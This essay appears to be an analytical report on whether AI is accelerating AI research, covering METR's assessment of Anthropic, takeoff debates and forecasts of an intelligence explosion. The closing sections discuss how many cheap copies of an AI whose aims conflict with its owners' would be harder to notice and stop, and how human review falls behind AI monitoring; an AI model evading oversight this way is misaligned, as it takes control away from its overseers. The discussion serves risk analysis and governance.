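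The obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic started to increase its training computation faster than before. METR is confident that this didn't cause the acceleration. If so, everything else has to account for the whole of it. Suppose that before October 2025 half of the models' progress came from larger training runs and half from better software, and that the first half has continued at the same pace. Software progress must then have become 2.8 times as fast, since

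0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, or about seven of the nine extra points a year in the example. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's employees believe that AI helps them far more than this. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the average for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

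Measures of output have similar problems. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code may not have been worth writing by hand.

Redwood Research's April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how strong such claims are. Taken literally, fourfold productivity means that Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI and all of its technical staff instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Claude was providing this much help.

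The most specific challenge to the 80% comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation for training models, but a company also uses computation to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computation for their experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from those extra chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

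software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone makes software progress 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and research computation makes it twice as fast. If research computation stayed fixed, AI would have to multiply effective labour by about 6.5 to make progress 2.8 times as fast, as in the example, on top of any growth that the old pace already required. If research computation grew in proportion, 2.8 times as much labour would be enough.

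Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration, and says this doesn't depend on the exact equation. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If AI labour and the computation that went with it together produced METR's 80%, labour's part would be 0.55 × 80% = 44%.

The cost argument concerns a program working on the computer it already has. Such a program can supply more labour but no more chips, so Tadepalli's lower figure is the better guide to what it could achieve. If the question is why Anthropic has accelerated, it is fair to credit AI with the extra computation as well, since Anthropic arguably would not have bought it if AI had not made it worthwhile. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam summarises, reach a compatible result. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and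 they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Some of its most important findings did. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that might speed up other developers.

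thezvi takes METR to be implying that the full evidence is stronger than the published case. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. There was disagreement within METR's team as well. The hidden pages therefore probably don't contain a single decisive measurement, and a reader who saw them might reach a different conclusion from METR's.

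In his reply, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to tell by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

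### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2 matters to Anthropic in particular because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Second, the acceleration must be plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to more computation or other inputs.

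Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

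By August 2026, Anthropic believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It now rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

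METR also examined this report, alongside its larger assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic then raised its estimates, first in September to a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5, and later to the 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In the filing for its planned share sale, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra judges from the published version of the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

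The published numbers don't settle this. METR's judgement of about double is close enough to the threshold, but it applies to well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress. METR also compared recent growth with growth over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate for part of that period, the policy's ratio would be lower than METR's. The second condition is also less certain if Tadepalli is right about research computation.

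### How the companies measure automated research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. According to the September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in their judgement of research could affect the result.

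If the ratings are consistent, the rise from February to August shows a large change in who does what. But even a perfectly accurate index of this kind would not measure speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without accelerating it if people would have finished that work just as fast, and it could double the pace by helping with all of the work while leading none of it.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. The technology site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention, so the system can be useful but does not run research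 on its own.

In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. OpenAI must have expected a benefit, since it could have used that computation for experiments. But the share may still be small if it started out tiny, and the increase doesn't measure how much OpenAI actually benefited.

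### Real research tasks are harder

As models improve, tests of their research ability become less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models that the relevant abilities are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Records of how AI performs in everyday work could fill part of this gap, and they look less impressive than the test results.

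OpenAI has published how often its AI succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind has published a similar chart for a single period. From these records, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible tasks and by faulty tools.

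Benchmarks suggest that AI models can complete much longer tasks. On METR's software tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at the same success rate. To estimate the length of task that newer models can complete, Naam uses a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rule predicts roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long. The actual lengths are a few minutes.

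Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, but an expert who knows the code may work up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but points out that a large gap remains. He thinks benchmarks also favor neat tasks, because a computer has to be able to mark each result as a success or failure.

His figures don't refute METR's assessment, which concerns a different company. Agents can also be a great help even if they reach 80% success only on short tasks. A researcher can usefully give an agent a two-hour task that it will probably fail, as long as checking the result takes only a few minutes and a success saves two hours. The slow growth in his figures is stronger evidence against a rapid acceleration. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% success grew far more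 slowly than the benchmark trend implied. If AI were becoming much better at AI research every month, faster growth in this length should be one of the first signs.

There is also less evidence about judgement than about coding. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. That is clear progress on single decisions, but a research project needs a long series of them, and an early mistake can make the later work worthless.

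Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

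This result comes from only two projects, and Anthropic's unreleased models are newer than both models tested. Still, it fits METR's finding that Claude mostly assists people. If engineering takes 60% of the time in a research project, an agent that does the engineering almost instantly makes the project at most 2.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, agents would need the judgement that those in these two projects lacked.

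## How long would the transition take, and what would it change?

Premise 6 is that a human-level program would cut its running costs within weeks or months, a task that would have taken human researchers many years. Published guesses about the speed of self-improvement range from minutes to centuries. People who give short times mostly consider how fast a program could come up with ideas, while people who give long ones consider what has to happen before an idea becomes useful.

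### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a blog they shared. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a single project's AI to go from modest ability to far surpassing everything else within weeks or even hours, a jump both men called "foom". Hanson agreed that AI might speed up the whole economy, but saw little reason to expect one small project to get far ahead of everyone else.

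In Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the argument starts from the difference between collecting the income from a bond and using it to buy more bonds. The first gives steady growth, y = mt. In the second, growth depends on how much there already is:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

Yudkowsky thought that progress would change just as sharply once an AI used its improvements to make further improvements. He expected it either to stall soon or to accelerate explosively. People could comfortably follow the pace only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

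One reader objected that the equation doesn't define a boundary between fast and slow. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ m, which is 35 years if m is 0.02 a year and two and a half days if m is 100 a year. Yudkowsky had answered a similar complaint by saying that human timescales are a small part of the possible range, so an AI's timescale probably wouldn't fall within it. But the same critic replied that people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for years, and that it would then depend on the human economy for a time. This is a good reply about the start of the process, which has to begin at a human pace, but it is weaker once programs do all the research.

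Yudkowsky also described how a slow program might suddenly speed up. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power, perhaps by earning the money to rent it. If that makes it improve itself ten times as fast, which was Yudkowsky's cautious guess, the improvements take five years instead of fifty. A large cut in running costs would have a similar effect without any new machines. Five years is still a long time, so a sudden takeoff also requires the later improvements to compound.

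Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that makes tools for making tools. It keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better ones, until it can enter and dominate most industries. Few investors would believe this plan, and Hanson wanted to know why a self-improving AI was more believable. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools hadn't helped the team enough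 in making better ones.

Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* relies mainly on economic history. Only three events have suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the world's overall capacity: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, until industry arrived. Hanson argues that each of the three events spread its gains more equally than the one before, and that all three came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He calls this a weak guide to the future, which is fair because it rests on only three cases. He also expected growth to speed up, and in his model of an economy staffed by copies of human minds, output doubles within months.

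*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side of the debate, although even he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. AI companies have so far looked more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's small project. The leading ones employ thousands of researchers, and rivals can usually catch up with them within months.

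### Would a new AI do better to trade?

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that attempts to build a program that could improve itself indefinitely had failed for half a century, and that the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". His objection also comes from economics. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, he applies an argument about trade to an AI that wants better hardware. If the AI is not a hardware expert, it will gain more by doing what it does best, perhaps writing software, and buying the hardware. If it is an expert, it can earn money by designing hardware for everyone, and should do only that.

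Suppose a month of work on its own code would let a program do the same thinking on 10% fewer chips, while a month of paid work would buy 20% more chips. The program should take the paid work. Its progress then depends on how fast other companies make chips, as Hanson would expect. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* states that an AI gains a compounding lead on its own only if self-improvement is both fast and faster than any other route to progress.

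But the value of a software saving grows with the size of the cluster. A 10% saving frees 100 chips out of 1,000 and 10,000 out of 100,000, while a month of paid work earns the same amount in both cases. Somebody also has to manufacture a chip before the program can buy it. Hall's argument is therefore strong for hardware but weaker for software, and the cost argument is about software. A company with many copies also doesn't have to choose, because some can earn money while others do research.

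### Bostrom's three speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the range from minutes to centuries in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). This formula is true by definition, so predicting the speed of the transition requires knowing how the two quantities change after AI reaches human level. Going from human level to radical superintelligence takes decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one.

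Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. He expected the effort put into improving the AI to rise, first because success would attract investors and then because the AI would do most of the work itself. He called the point where the AI starts doing most of the work the crossover. He also thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, might fall, since a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, or its owners could buy far more hardware.

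The notes argue that developers would already have used these resources to reach human level. This has been right so far, since developers train models on internet text, using enormous clusters, long before the models can do a researcher's job. The notes also show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google made its search 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast.

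### What better thinking can't hurry

An AI may design a better successor in an afternoon, but it still has to train it. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation needs a three-month run and the next can't start until it ends, four generations take a year, however quickly each one is designed. Training time doesn't limit how much each generation improves. To go from 1,000 chips to one in that year, as in the earlier example, each generation would have to cut the number of chips by a factor of about 5.6, since 5.6^4 is about 1,000.

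Eth and Davidson also treat the months that retraining takes as a possible bottleneck, but think there are ways around it. If the goal is to do the same thinking with less computation, training itself may get shorter. Suppose each run takes half as long as the one before. Four runs then take

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 ≈ 5.6 months

Testing and approval don't get shorter in the same way. Suppose each new model needs two weeks of tests, and people then take two weeks to decide whether to use it.

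| What each generation needs | Time for four generations |
| --- | --- |
| Three months of training | 12 months |
| Three months of training, two weeks of tests, two weeks for approval | 16 months |
| The same, with each training run half as long as the last | 9.6 months |

In the last row, tests and approval take four of the 9.6 months, and by the fourth generation they take more than twice as long as training. AI can run many test questions at once, but some faults appear only after weeks of use. People could approve models faster by checking less, and a company that feared losing its lead might be tempted to do so.

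Experiments cause delays even when there are plenty of chips. A thousand copies of the AI can run a thousand independent experiments at once. But if twenty experiments take two days each, and each depends on the result of the one before, the series takes 40 days however many researchers there are.

Some changes avoid most of these delays. A program can speed up the code that runs it and give the new version to every copy the same day. It can also change its scaffold, as AIDE² did seven times in eight days, or improve a finished model with a little further training. These savings are the most likely to arrive within weeks. However, companies have already made many of them, so larger savings will probably need a new model, which would take months.

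80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that few people now think an overnight explosion is plausible, for much the same reasons, but that a big leap within months is possible.

### Forecasts with numbers

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much and how quickly software improvements alone could advance AI after AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that these improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Each year of progress includes gains from both chips and software. With training computation growing 4.5-fold a year and software improving threefold, three years of progress equals a roughly 2,500-fold increase in training computation. The estimate rests on guesses about the initial speed-up, how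 quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its limits.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reports newer figures, including some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes research projects of several months by mid-2028. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The extrapolations rely on METR's time horizon continuing to double about every three months, as it has since 2024. Going from one-day tasks to tasks of 64 working days, or about three months' work, takes six doublings. That would take 18 months at the recent rate, or three and a half years at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. The extrapolations also rely on success on test tasks carrying over to real research, which so far it often hasn't.

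Their second figure starts from the day when AI can do all AI research. If the returns to research (r) stay at about 1.4, the average of three published estimates, and nothing else slows progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But two of the three estimates have ranges that extend below 1, and if r is below 1, progress would slow down instead.

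In this calculation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, enough for a thousandfold gain, would take just under 18 months. From the third doubling on, each takes less than three months, and the tenth takes about 12 days. If every doubling needed its own three-month training run, and research continued during the run, the ten would take about 32 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress.

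Cotra published a shorter forecast in November, the day after METR's assessment of Anthropic. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Using a calculation similar to Tadepalli's, she estimates that AI must already make Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

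How much progress the next two years bring depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. At a steady double pace, they bring four years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles every six months, starting from double, the first year brings three years of progress and the second brings twelve. METR's assessment established, at most, the doubled pace. By Cotra's own reasoning, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold that pace, because ideas get harder to find, and it would have to grow even faster for her forecast to come true. Her forecast is also about ability, so even if it comes true, the first superintelligent system could be very expensive to run.

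### More copies on the same machines

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI's chips can produce around 10^13 tokens a day, and AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a limit of eight hours. Dividing the daily output by the tokens used per task gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million.

This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as a current model, which contradicts premise 1. If it needed 1,000 times as much computation, the same chips could run only 20,000 researchers. Cutting the computation a thousandfold would then raise the number to 20 million without any new data centres. The price of a fixed level of ability has recently fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same money could run 100 times as many copies after between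 eight months and a little over two years, though part of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware.

Many of the worst things people could do with AI require many skilled people, who are hard to find and may refuse to help. A group developing a biological weapon needs experts, and a leader trying to seize power needs thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate. Cheap copies of the AI could replace some of these people, though not the ones who do physical work. If the AI has aims that conflict with its owners' aims, having more copies of it also makes the AI harder to notice and stop.

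### Smaller computers and rules about training

A program that occupies 1,000 chips needs a data centre, a lot of electricity and an owner whom a government can identify. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and ways to pause particular jobs in an emergency. These measures would be much less effective for a program that runs on one chip in an office. Chan and colleagues also cite a May 2026 analysis that found open models only four months behind the best closed ones, so a capable model could soon be available to anyone with that chip. Wider access could also be a benefit, because one company or state would find it harder to keep the power to itself.

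Some laws identify dangerous models by the computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose training a model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. After a tenfold saving, a developer can train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. A tenfold saving takes about two years if software improves threefold a year, or ten months at the 16-fold yearly rate for catching up with an existing capability.

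The European Commission can lower the threshold or add models on other grounds. But a limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover many ordinary models, including the earlier 27-billion-weight example, which took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A training threshold can also miss models that improve without much more training, through a better scaffold or longer reasoning. It is still somewhat useful because the first model to reach a new level of ability will probably come from a very large training run. For the strictest reporting and auditing, Chan and colleagues suggest looking at what a company's systems can do in AI research. That tracks the danger more closely, but it requires testing each system, whereas a developer can calculate training computation before a run begins.

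### Less warning, and faster defence

Outsiders can see new data centres going up over several years, but a software saving may come from a few lines of code inside a company that has no duty to disclose it. Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them, so governments could learn of a large saving only after thousands of copies were already running. As Shulman and Sandberg argue about cheap hardware, the effects appear more abruptly if more chips already exist when the software arrives. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses and to require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient.

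Defenders get the same savings. If searching software for weaknesses becomes ten times cheaper, the company that wrote the software can search ten times as much of it before an attacker does. Attack and defence could speed up together in digital fields, although organisations still have to install the repairs. Attackers have more of an advantage in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

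Lower running costs help overseers in a similar way. A company that runs ten times as many agents on the same chips can also run ten times as many programs to monitor them, and can test each new version more extensively. But people can't review work any faster than before. If agents write 1,000 reports a day and the staff can read 100, people check a tenth of the work. With ten times as many agents, they check a hundredth and have to rely on the monitoring programs for the rest. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and report that recent models have become harder to oversee.
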